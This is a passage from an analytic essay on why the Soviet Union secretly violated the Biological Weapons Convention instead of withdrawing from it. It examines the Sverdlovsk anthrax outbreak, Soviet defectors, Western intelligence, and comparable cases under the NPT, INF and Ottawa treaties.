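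The damage from contradicting earlier statements explains why Soviet leaders neither confessed nor withdrew, but not why the program survived. They could have secretly closed the laboratories and made their denials true, which was roughly what the Politburo seemed to be promising for the stockpiles in 1986.

### Who could withdraw and who was cheating

Concealment continued partly because the leadership had trouble controlling the program. Koblentz argues that extreme secrecy widens the gap between what political leaders and program managers know, which lets managers conceal embarrassing facts, escape review and obstruct policies they dislike. Democracies have had the same trouble. After Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons, CIA scientists kept a small stock, which came to light only in a congressional investigation in 1975. In South Africa, a military committee approved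 large sums for a chemical and biological program whose activities it did not understand.

Koblentz describes a secret decree of May 1990 in which Gorbachev ordered Biopreparat to stop research, development and testing. Kalinin got a loophole into the text that let funding continue. He also kept the text from the institute heads, so they waited for instructions from headquarters that never came. The decree's main effect was to hide the work better from the civilians in the Kremlin. Koblentz takes this account from Alibek's memoir and a book by two journalists, so it rests on recollection, and Alibek was describing Kalinin, his own boss. But it fits the extensions that Kalinin and the ministry had been winning for years.

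Only a state can withdraw from the BWC, so in the Soviet case the decision belonged to the top leadership. Leitenberg's slides list just four men who "know everything" in 1990: Yazov, Zaikov, Gorbachev and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Leitenberg adds that the Military-Industrial Commission presumably knew as well. Shevardnadze, whose Foreign Ministry would have sent any notice of withdrawal, is not on the list. Other civilian officials had to investigate for themselves. In an internal note of 1991, the office of the state adviser on ecology used military prosecutors' files to conclude that the Ministry of Defense had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

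An exit clause can influence only people with the authority to use it. Kalinin could not have taken the Soviet Union out of the treaty, and he had little reason to want to, because his organization depended on a program that the government funded without examining it closely.

Some politicians also knew about the deception, though. The Central Committee approved the 1986 measure, whose text refers openly to the production of biological weapons. A Politburo commission heard about the cover stories in 1989. Karpov knew that the formal reply was false when Alibek handed it to him. The managers' superiors knew that the program existed, and the managers seem to have misled them mostly about its size and how fast it was being closed.

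### What Gorbachev knew and what he could do

Leitenberg writes that the documents establish "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program. Hoffman agrees that Gorbachev knew by 1990 but is more cautious about earlier years. He thinks it extremely likely that the 1986 measure came to Gorbachev's attention, and that Gorbachev must have known about the July 1989 discussion, which he did not attend. The first document known to have given Gorbachev details is Zaikov's letter of May 15, 1990, so his denials after that date were knowingly false. The evidence that he knew earlier is strong but circumstantial.

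It is harder to say why Gorbachev failed to stop the program, given what he did elsewhere. Leitenberg attributes the failure mainly to political weakness. By 1990 Gorbachev faced the end of the Warsaw Pact, food shortages, independence movements and Boris Yeltsin's challenge, and he depended on the same military and KGB hard-liners he would have had to confront. The British and American governments did not want to weaken him further. Anatoly Chernyaev, a close adviser, told Hoffman that Gorbachev "didn't know how to exercise his control."

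Gorbachev's political weakness explains the concealment in 1990 and 1991 better than it explains the concealment in earlier years. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. In July 1989, the month of the commission's meeting, he overruled the KGB to let American scientists measure the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship.

For that earlier period, the more convincing explanation is that the military deceived Gorbachev. His closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the program down and never did, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2009). The delays in the documents support this account, though a loyal aide might offer such an excuse anyway. Gorbachev also had less reason to check, because he cared most about nuclear arms.

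Hoffman also suggests that Gorbachev feared for his reputation abroad. Some evidence of how he thought about disclosure comes from November 1988, when he warned senior officials that if the country published its true military spending, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell." Unlike high spending, which was only embarrassing, the germ weapons program was illegal, and he had been in charge of it for more than three years.

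Some Soviet officials have proposed that the leadership valued the weapons as a military reserve, and Hoffman's slides include the idea that Gorbachev wanted something to counter Reagan's missile defense plan. Hoffman doubts that Gorbachev kept the program for its military value. Gorbachev's other decisions support this doubt, since he refused to build a Soviet copy of the American missile shield and was cutting his own army.

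### The option nobody raised

No official in these documents is known to have proposed leaving the treaty. Shevardnadze's talking points don't mention withdrawal in either version, and Hoffman and Leitenberg report no discussion of it in the other papers.

The lack of any mention of withdrawal in the late-1980s documents is fairly informative, because officials spent several years discussing what to do about inspectors and foreign questions. They considered destroying stocks, disguising plants, disclosing a little and denying everything. If anyone senior had thought of withdrawing under Article XIII, Shevardnadze's question in July 1989 was an obvious moment to bring it up. Most likely nobody saw withdrawal as a serious possibility, since Gorbachev had staked his foreign policy on disarmament.

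The papers are much weaker evidence about the 1970s, when a handful of men could have settled the matter without writing anything down. They also cannot show what would have changed if withdrawal had carried milder consequences. Officials may have ignored withdrawal because they feared the consequences or because they never considered it, and Katayev's files would look the same either way.

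## How likely detection was, and what followed exposure

The historical record offers some evidence about two quantities in the earlier model, the chance of exposure and the loss that follows it. The treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years before an insider described the Soviet program to a Western government. Before that, the program came closest to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in a Soviet city with a secret germ laboratory.

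### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million people and lay about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. A military microbiology institute, Compound 19, stood in the south of the city. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on meat from infected animals. Local authorities put up posters warning residents about uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and officials at highway checkpoints burned meat arriving from the south. The KGB took the hospital records. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said later that "we all understood that this was utter nonsense," according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

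The news reached the West in garbled form. In October 1979 *Possev*, a small Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, reported that thousands had died after a bacteriological accident in Novosibirsk, the wrong city. In January 1980 it described an explosion at a military settlement in Sverdlovsk, and it later admitted that both stories were about the same event. A German tabloid picked up the second version. On March 18, 1980, the US State Department said publicly that the outbreak raised questions about Soviet compliance with the BWC.

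Some Western scientists doubted the American allegations. The biochemist Zhores Medvedev (1980), a Soviet exile working in London, traced nearly all the press reports back to *Possev*. According to the press reports, 30 to 40 people died every day for a month. Medvedev thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so a single cloud of spores could not have caused deaths for that long. He accepted that a laboratory accident might have happened but saw no evidence of a weapon, since a plant making anthrax vaccine would also grow the bacteria in bulk. Martin Kaplan, the head of Pugwash, sent Medvedev's article to Israelyan, the Soviet disarmament delegate in Geneva, and told him that it cast considerable further doubt on the American allegations.

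In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the Sverdlovsk outbreak came to the United States to present the official account. They described 96 cases: 79 intestinal, 64 of them fatal, and 17 on the skin, none fatal. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the doctors' case plausible but wanted more evidence.

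But the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated from Soviet data that the whole country should expect about seventeen intestinal cases a year, and the doctors were describing more than four times that number in one city in about six weeks. A very large batch of bad meat could have caused this, so the comparison doesn't refute the story, but it was a reason for suspicion that anyone could have checked.

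### Mapping the victims against the wind

Meselson and his colleagues got into the city in June 1992 and August 1993. Without the hospital records, they had to work out who had fallen ill, starting from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They checked the list against gravestones, autopsy notes and lists that hospitals had kept, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their relatives. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

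The interviews were meant to establish where each person had been before falling ill. Meselson and colleagues knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked, and mapped each one's probable daytime location in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

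Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped fix the date. They were army reservists who had attended classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday, April 2. The first recorded illness came on April 4. Records from the city's airport show that, between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

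Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometers from the compound, and the first sheep died there on April 5. Contaminated meat would not spread disease in a straight line downwind of the compound.

A Russian newspaper had published the objection that a leak from Compound 19 should have struck hardest nearby. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels. In their model, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers downwind, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4, because the thinner cloud reached more people.

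They also answered Medvedev's point about timing. If everyone inhaled the spores on April 2, the people who died fell ill up to 43 days later, most commonly after nine or ten days. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* describes damage to the lymph nodes of the chest that is diagnostic of inhaled anthrax. Only nine of the 42 had inflamed lymph nodes in the abdomen, which would be expected if they had eaten infected meat.

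This settled the cause of the outbreak about as firmly as was possible thirteen years later, but not whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officers at the compound said they had been working on an anthrax vaccine, which the BWC allows, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that it was still not known what the compound was doing. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had been released. A laboratory doing permitted research could easily hold that much, so the evidence that best proved the leak also made it look less like proof of a weapons factory.

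### Why nobody filed a complaint

The United States repeatedly asked Moscow for an explanation but never took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet veto was reason enough not to. A complaint was also supposed to include all possible evidence, and in 1980 the Americans had rumors from the émigré press, some intelligence they would not have wanted to reveal, and reports from four Soviet informants. The most useful informant was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims, and a detailed complaint might have led the KGB to him.

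The milder route, consultation under Article V, was still largely undefined. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist on the treaty, writes in The Trench (2022) that its members agreed on the idea of a formal consultative meeting only in 1980, at their first review conference, and worked out the procedure in 1986 and 1991. A government that wants such a meeting must apply to the three depositaries, which in 1980 included the Soviet Union.

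By August 2022 members had called only two such meetings. The first was in August 1997, after Cuba accused the United States earlier that year of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft that had crossed the island. Cuba asked for a body to investigate, but the United States objected and none was set up. In December the British chairman reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". Zanders thinks the meeting managed the dispute well, which is probably right, but its outcome would not have worried a government planning to cheat.

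### What Western intelligence knew before 1989

American analysts had suspected the Soviet Union for decades. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), which compares the Soviet and Iraqi programs, reviews the declassified record. By 1965 the analysts had captured German files and aerial photographs pointing to Vozrozhdeniye Island as a germ weapons test site, but they declined to call it one, partly because the test grids looked small and the island had no sophisticated airstrip. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviets were doing research and had some ability to retaliate, but that their military was skeptical of the weapons.

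The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet was right that the Soviets were violating the treaty, but much of its detail was wrong.

| Question | Defense Intelligence Agency in 1986 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Leak from a military institute | The same |
| Spores released | Up to 10 kilograms | A few milligrams to nearly a gram, by the estimate of Meselson and colleagues |
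| People infected | Reportedly 1,000 or more | 77 documented cases |
| Who ran the program | The army's Chemical Troops | The 15th Directorate, with Biopreparat as its civilian arm |
| Disease agents | Anthrax, plague, tularemia and cholera, besides toxins | Smallpox, Marburg virus and others as well; Zilinskas does not list cholera |

If Meselson and colleagues are right, the agency's estimate of the amount of spores was at least ten thousand times too high. Smithson, who relies partly on Alibek, gives about 100 grams, which would still make the agency's upper figure a hundred times too large. The chapter on organization also leaves out Biopreparat, the largest part of the program.

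The errors gave doubters something to attack. Doug MacEachin, who was in charge of arms control at the CIA, said that the estimates of the 1980s "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. The booklet also repeated the American charge that the Soviets had supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists had argued that the supposed poison, known as yellow rain, was bee droppings. Readers who thought Washington had been wrong about yellow rain had some reason to doubt its claims about Sverdlovsk.

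In 1971 a field test of smallpox on Vozrozhdeniye Island led to an outbreak in the port of Aralsk, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Soviet health authorities kept it secret, and Western intelligence apparently did not learn of it at the time. Although the outbreak came before the treaty took effect, it is evidence against the idea that such a dangerous program would inevitably be discovered.

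### Why the factories were hard to find

Unlike a missile silo, a germ weapons plant is hard to identify from above, because it looks like a plant that makes vaccines or animal feed, and it may well make those too. Many Biopreparat plants sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one building held ten fermenters, each four stories high and able to hold 20,000 liters, and could have produced 300 tons of anthrax in ten months. Smithson, who has visited sixteen of the program's sites, says the outside of the buildings gave little hint of this.

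Even an observer inside the laboratory would see much the same experiments in weapons work as in public health research. The Defense Intelligence Agency pointed out that public health researchers also study how virulent a germ is and how it behaves in the air.

Iraq, which had signed the BWC but not ratified it, offers an unusually clear test of how well outsiders could detect a hidden biological weapons program. Its program employed about 500 people, compared with about 65,000 in the Soviet one. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts chose bombing targets by looking for fences, guard towers and heavy air-handling equipment, so the target list shows which sites they believed were part of the program.

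They missed Al Hakam, the main factory, although it stood alone in the desert under heavy guard. They knew about Al Daura, a vaccine plant that Iraq had converted to make botulinum toxin, but it had few visible defenses and they left it alone. They destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the program. Bombs hit nineteen storage bunkers but none of the places where Iraq had put its filled weapons.

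United Nations inspectors then uncovered what the satellites could not, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made the agents. Smithson rightly takes this as proof that biological inspections can work. But the inspectors took four years, even with the powers they had because Iraq had been defeated and the Security Council had passed a resolution. An arms treaty among equals is unlikely to grant inspectors such powers.

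Intelligence agencies have also reported programs that did not exist. In 2002 American agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons program with mobile laboratories. It had none, and the laboratory claim rested on one defector. An honest government may therefore be accused, and a guilty one can cite such mistakes in its denials.

### What the defectors added

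Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad before he defected to Britain. Most accounts date his defection to October 1989, though Zilinskas gives March. October fits better with the Kremlin papers, which show officials drafting answers about Sverdlovsk by December. Pasechnik showed the British and Americans that the program was far larger than they had thought. He also disproved the assumption, common in both governments, that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

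His evidence led to the private protest of May 1990 and to visits by British and American experts, who toured seven sites in the Soviet Union and later Russia in 1991, 1993 and 1994. Staff there had memorized cover stories and hidden whatever they could move. The visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive aerosols, specialized milling machines and far more protective equipment than the stated work required. They believed that their hosts, who denied everything, had misrepresented the plague research.

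Ken Alibek joined a Soviet team's return visit to American sites in December 1991 and concluded that the secret American program he had heard about for years did not exist. He defected in 1992. As Biopreparat's deputy director, he knew much more than Pasechnik about the whole organization, including its genetic engineering, production capacity and plans for war.

Even then, some listeners did not believe Alibek. A scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute called his account of engineered germs "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only when a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another weapons scientist who moved to the United States, said intelligence officers waited eight years to question him. These are the defectors' recollections, and people who feel ignored may exaggerate. The CIA and the Defense Department had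 some grounds for caution, since they thought Alibek overstated how much agent the Soviet Union made each year.

Pasechnik defected about fourteen and a half years after the treaty entered into force. One exposure in that time naively suggests a risk of about 7 percent a year, but a single event is thin evidence, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 25 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as exposure. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions within five years, and Moscow could tolerate that. It could not easily withstand testimony from a senior witness, but the secret police could do more to prevent such testimony than any foreign government could do to obtain it.

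### What exposure cost

The first penalty for the Soviet Union may have come from rumors about the Sverdlovsk accident. Medvedev believed they helped persuade the US House of Representatives to support work on a new kind of chemical weapon. But he was arguing against the chemical program and may have overstated the connection.

After 1989, the main penalty was private pressure. Smithson judges that Britain and the United States never applied enough political or economic pressure to close the program.

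The collapse of the Soviet Union had a greater effect. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 epidemic, and late in 1991 he ordered an adviser to find out what had caused it. Military leaders were asking Alibek and others for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the program and hide it, but in January 1992 Yeltsin admitted the violation. In April he banned the work by decree, and in May a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. His government cut the budgets severely. Obolensk, one of the main research centers, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996.

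In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised to open its facilities to visits and the three governments agreed to work out how to confirm that the program was over. The same month, Russian deputy foreign minister Grigory Berdennikov said that the country had been violating the convention and that its program had run from 1946 until March 1992.

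The visits took place only at nonmilitary sites. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military sites, which mattered most, and the process ended in 1996 without a finding on whether Russia was complying. NTI attributes this partly to competing political priorities and doubts about Russian openness. It also notes that many of the officers who had run the weapons program now controlled both Russia's biological defense work and the commission overseeing disarmament. Western governments did not punish Russia when the visits stopped.

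According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, about fifty research and production centers across the former Soviet Union had worked for the program and had since lost much or all of their funding. This raised fears that their staff would sell what they knew. Igor Domaradskij, a former Biopreparat scientist, wrote that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. Iran was reportedly offering some scientists $5,000 a month.

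The largest Western response was a center in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists grants for peaceful research, typically $400 to $700 a month. According to Issues in Science and Technology, it had spent nearly $190 million by 1999, though most of the 17,800 recipients were nuclear and missile experts and only 1,055 came from biology. The United States also spent $1.5 million on security for the virus collection at Vector and later helped demolish the plant at Stepnogorsk. Some members of Congress objected that research grants would help Russia keep its weapons teams together.

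The money went to underpaid scientists and to demolishing factories, and the generals who had wanted the program got little from it, so it would be too cynical to call it a reward for cheating. But a government looking at the episode would not conclude that violators can expect sanctions.

### Russia's return to denial

Russia began to retreat from the admission almost at once. In its 1992 declaration to the United Nations, it acknowledged past offensive work but said that poor methods and equipment had kept the work from achieving anything of military importance. That September, the chairman of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee doubted in print that the Sverdlovsk infection had come from the military compound. Russian diplomats again blamed contaminated meat. Zilinskas dates the full reversal to 1999, when Vladimir Putin became acting president. Russia has since maintained that the Soviet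 program was purely defensive.

The US government does not accept this. In 2020 it repeated its concern that Russia had maintained an offensive program, and complained that Russia had reported "nothing new to declare" every year since 1992. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published that April, warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns under the BWC, the Washington Times (2025) reported. Smithson adds that the Americans found Russia was "extensively modernizing" sites inherited from the Soviet program, including the military virus institute at Sergiev Posad. A country may modernize a laboratory for defense, and no outsider has been allowed in to inspect the work, so in this respect little has changed since 1986.

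The treaty still has no routine inspections. Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a protocol that would have added some, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In December 2022 the members set up a working group on issues including verification and gave it until the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The United States has since proposed an AI system to monitor compliance. Smithson thinks that even a useful system would not remove the need for inspections, because somebody has to produce concrete evidence and dismantle what they find.

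### What Moscow could have expected in 1971

We can apply these figures to the state in the model that valued secrecy, whose weapon was worth 6 in secret and took 1 to conceal. It gains from cheating as long as the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss is less than 5. At 7 percent a year, the chance of exposure over seventeen years is about 70 percent. The example set the loss at 10, half of which was the end of the rival's restraint. The expected loss is therefore 7, more than the 5 the state gains, so cheating is a mistake in this example.

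But the United States did not resume making germ weapons, even after it was sure of the Soviet violation. If the rival still refrains after exposure, the loss is only 5 and the expected loss 3.5, so cheating is worthwhile. The result depends less on the chance of getting caught than on how the Americans would respond, as Iklé had argued in general terms ten years before the Soviet decision. A late exposure also does less damage than in the model, since by then the cheater has had the weapon for years.

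Hindsight is an unreliable guide to the Kremlin's thinking in 1971, because nobody there could have known that exposure would come as the Soviet state was falling apart, when Western leaders were more concerned with keeping Gorbachev and then Yeltsin in office than with punishing them. If Pasechnik had defected in 1976, while détente continued and the American weapons scientists were still of working age, the reaction might have been much harsher.

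The leadership knew that the draft treaty provided for no inspections and left Moscow a veto over complaints, and that in four decades nobody abroad had proved much about the old program. That is enough to explain why anyone in the Politburo who weighed the risk of cheating would have considered it low.

The muted reaction to Sverdlovsk is better evidence about why the program continued. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders had seen an accident that killed dozens of people reach the front pages of Western newspapers and lead only to diplomatic notes and an argument among scientists. The government had been nervous in 1975, but after Sverdlovsk it had less reason to be, and it had no new reason to consider leaving the treaty.

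The people who took the risk also never had to answer for it. Brezhnev died in 1982, Ovchinnikov in 1988 and Smirnov in 1989. Gorbachev had to face the questions about a program that others had started when he was a regional party official in Stavropol.

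## What other treaties show about the choice between leaving and cheating

Around 1950 the Soviet Union and eight of its Eastern European allies quit the World Health Organization (WHO), whose constitution has no withdrawal clause. Helfer (2005) lists this among several cases in which states left an organization without such a clause. All of them rejoined within a few years and accepted the organization's account that they had only stopped taking part for a while. Yet the Soviet Union stayed in the BWC, which it could have left on three months' notice. Unlike WHO membership, BWC membership helped it hide a weapons program.

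The Soviet case alone can't show what exit clauses do in general, because we can't observe what the Soviet Union would have done under a different Article XIII. But other governments have also had to choose between leaving a weapons treaty and secretly breaking it, and they haven't all made the same choice.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on December 12, 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. The treaty's exit clause, worded almost the same as the BWC's, lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Unlike the BWC, the NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. North Korea put these off until 1992.

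In May 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors then took samples at its reprocessing plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and on March 12 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

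North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT on June 11, 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In October 1994 the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea later began secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and American officials confronted it in October 2002. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether it left lawfully.

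North Korea also said in its 2003 announcement that it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons. In February 2005 it declared it had made some, and on October 9, 2006 it tested one. So even a state that withdraws openly may keep lying about the weapon.

North Korea cheated for as long as secrecy was useful, then left the treaty. Until it had a working bomb, exposure could have led to an attack, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site in 1994. Once it had a bomb, it wanted its enemies to know. The exit clause did not prevent the secret work, but it gave North Korea a way out when inspectors got too close. Its 1993 threat to withdraw also led the United States to negotiate, which largely fits Helfer's account of exit as a bargaining tool.

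### Russia's banned cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Either side could leave on six months' notice. The treaty's on-site inspections ended on schedule in May 2001.

Russian leaders openly disliked the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In February 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that it bound Russia while other countries, several of them close to Russia's borders, were free to build the missiles it banned. A few days later the chief of the General Staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, said that Russia might withdraw. Russia stayed in the treaty but developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

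Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had done this. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought the secret development had probably begun by the mid-2000s, so it may have started before the public complaints.

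The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in July 2014, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left on August 2. Russia still denies the violation and says that the disputed missile can fly only 480 kilometers. The public has to rely mostly on American intelligence, although allied governments that saw the evidence agreed with the American conclusion.

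No Soviet official is known to have proposed leaving the BWC, so its withdrawal clause may have failed simply because nobody thought about using it. That can't explain Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, because Russian leaders discussed withdrawal in public before they cheated. Russia most likely stayed in the treaty because leaving would have freed the United States to put its own missiles back in Europe, within a few minutes' flight of Russian targets. Secrecy delayed the American response to the banned 9M729 missile by roughly a decade, though it did not make the missile more destructive, as it would have made a germ weapon.

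### Iraq and the treaty it had only signed

Iraq signed the BWC in May 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after losing the Gulf War. During its main biological weapons program it was a signatory but not a full party. Under international law, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. Iraq could have ended this weak obligation with a short public statement, but it made no such statement and hid the program instead.

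Iraq's reasons for hiding its program had little to do with the treaty. Smithson traces the program's revival to June 7, 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and Iraqi leaders began to see germ weapons as an alternative. The program restarted in 1983. Having lost a reactor to an air raid, Iraq had an obvious reason to keep its next project secret. It also needed foreign suppliers, and an open weapons program would have made buying from them much harder. Iraq bought 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, by telling sellers it was for health ministry laboratories, and said its filling machines were for biological pesticides.

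Saddam Hussein understood the deterrent value he was giving up by hiding his weapons. He told his officers in 1984 that threatening an enemy with a weapon could work better than using it, and he put the effect of a threat at 60 percent and that of a bombing at 40 percent. Smithson also quotes him boasting that Iraq's biological weapons could still kill forty years later, an apparent reference to anthrax spores. He seems to have wanted the deterrent eventually but needed secrecy while he was building it, much as North Korea did.

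The BWC did little to restrain Israel, the enemy Iraq feared most in biological warfare. Israel had never signed the treaty, and Saddam believed that Israel had every kind of unconventional weapon. Iran had ratified it, but Iraq would have benefited from Iran's compliance whether or not Iraq itself joined.

After the war, the exit clause became irrelevant for a different reason. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons, and leaving the BWC would not have lifted that order. Iraq ratified the treaty two months later and went on denying that it had ever made the weapons.

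### Five European states and the landmine ban

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. A party may leave by giving six months' notice and fully explaining its reasons. If it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over.

Five European members used this clause in the summer of 2025:

| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
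|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

MAG, a charity that clears mines, expressed regret when the Baltic states' withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty took effect. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland was the last of five countries to leave. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 all five had left and the treaty still bound 162 countries.

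Each government said why it was leaving. Poland argued in its notice that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland wanted to be ready for long and large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Latvia wrote that it had not produced, stockpiled or used anti-personnel mines since joining in 2005, and that it had finished destroying its old stocks in 2010. It blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine for its change of mind (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Latvia also told the other members in Geneva that its parliament had made the decision on April 16, more than two months before the notice (Latvia, 2025).

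*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish defense research agency FOI, attributes the Finnish reversal mainly to a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. Other causes included political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances. Finland thus joined honestly and came to regret it, which is the situation exit clauses are meant for.

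Finland gave notice that it would leave the Ottawa Convention before it began preparing to bring back landmines. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* explained that leaving would allow the country to start planning for their return. In October 2026, The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин*, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reported plans to buy a million mines for about 100 million euros by 2028. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, adds that Finland is moving to restart domestic production. The Soviet Union, by contrast, approved its biological weapons program before it signed the treaty banning such weapons.

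Ukraine wanted mines too but could not leave the same way, because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until its war with Russia ended. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty from July 17, 2025, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). The treaty does not allow suspension. Helfer calls such open violations "noisy" breaches and distinguishes them from secret cheating. But Ukraine may not have been open about its violations from the start. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian forces had scattered banned mines around the city of Izium in 2022.

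### Which cases fit the model

The table applies the main considerations from the earlier model to each case.

| State and treaty | Could it leave lawfully? | Did the weapon's value depend on secrecy? | Did it gain from others' restraint? | How easily could outsiders see a breach? | What did it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, BWC | Yes, on three months' notice | Heavily | Yes, from the United States | With great difficulty | Cheated until it collapsed |
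| North Korea, NPT | Yes, on three months' notice | Yes, until it had a bomb | Yes, from South Korea and Japan | Fairly easily once inspectors arrived, though enrichment was easier to hide | Cheated, then left |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Yes, on six months' notice | Somewhat, because secrecy delayed a response | Yes, from the United States | Flight tests were visible, but their meaning was open to dispute | Cheated and denied it |
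| Iraq, BWC | It had not ratified and could simply have refused to | Yes, during the buildup | A little | With great difficulty | Hid its program |
| Five European states, Ottawa Treaty | Yes, on six months' notice | No | Very little, because Russia never joined | Fairly easily | Left |
| Ukraine, Ottawa Treaty | Not during the war | No | Very little | Fairly easily | Suspended the treaty openly |

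The five European states fit the model best. In the model, if leaving carries no penalty, it is better than cheating when the expected loss from cheating exceeds the combined value of the rival's restraint and of secrecy. Russia, the enemy they feared, was not a party to the treaty, so they had no Russian restraint to lose by leaving. Belarus, which Poland's notice also names, is a party, but Poland's military was unlikely to rely on that. Secrecy added nothing either, because a minefield works partly by discouraging an attack. Without those two benefits, even a small burden of concealment makes leaving better than cheating.

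Iraq had not fully joined the treaty, so it could have left with almost no consequences, but it still kept its weapons program secret. Of these cases, Iraq's is the clearest evidence that an easy exit is not enough by itself to make a country reveal such a program.

Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty also fits the model if Russia put a high value on American restraint, which is likely but hard to prove. North Korea fits only if the values in the model can change over time. If it had made a single choice, it would have either cheated or left, but it did both. Secrecy protected its bomb program while the bomb was unfinished, but a finished bomb could deter other countries only if they knew about it.

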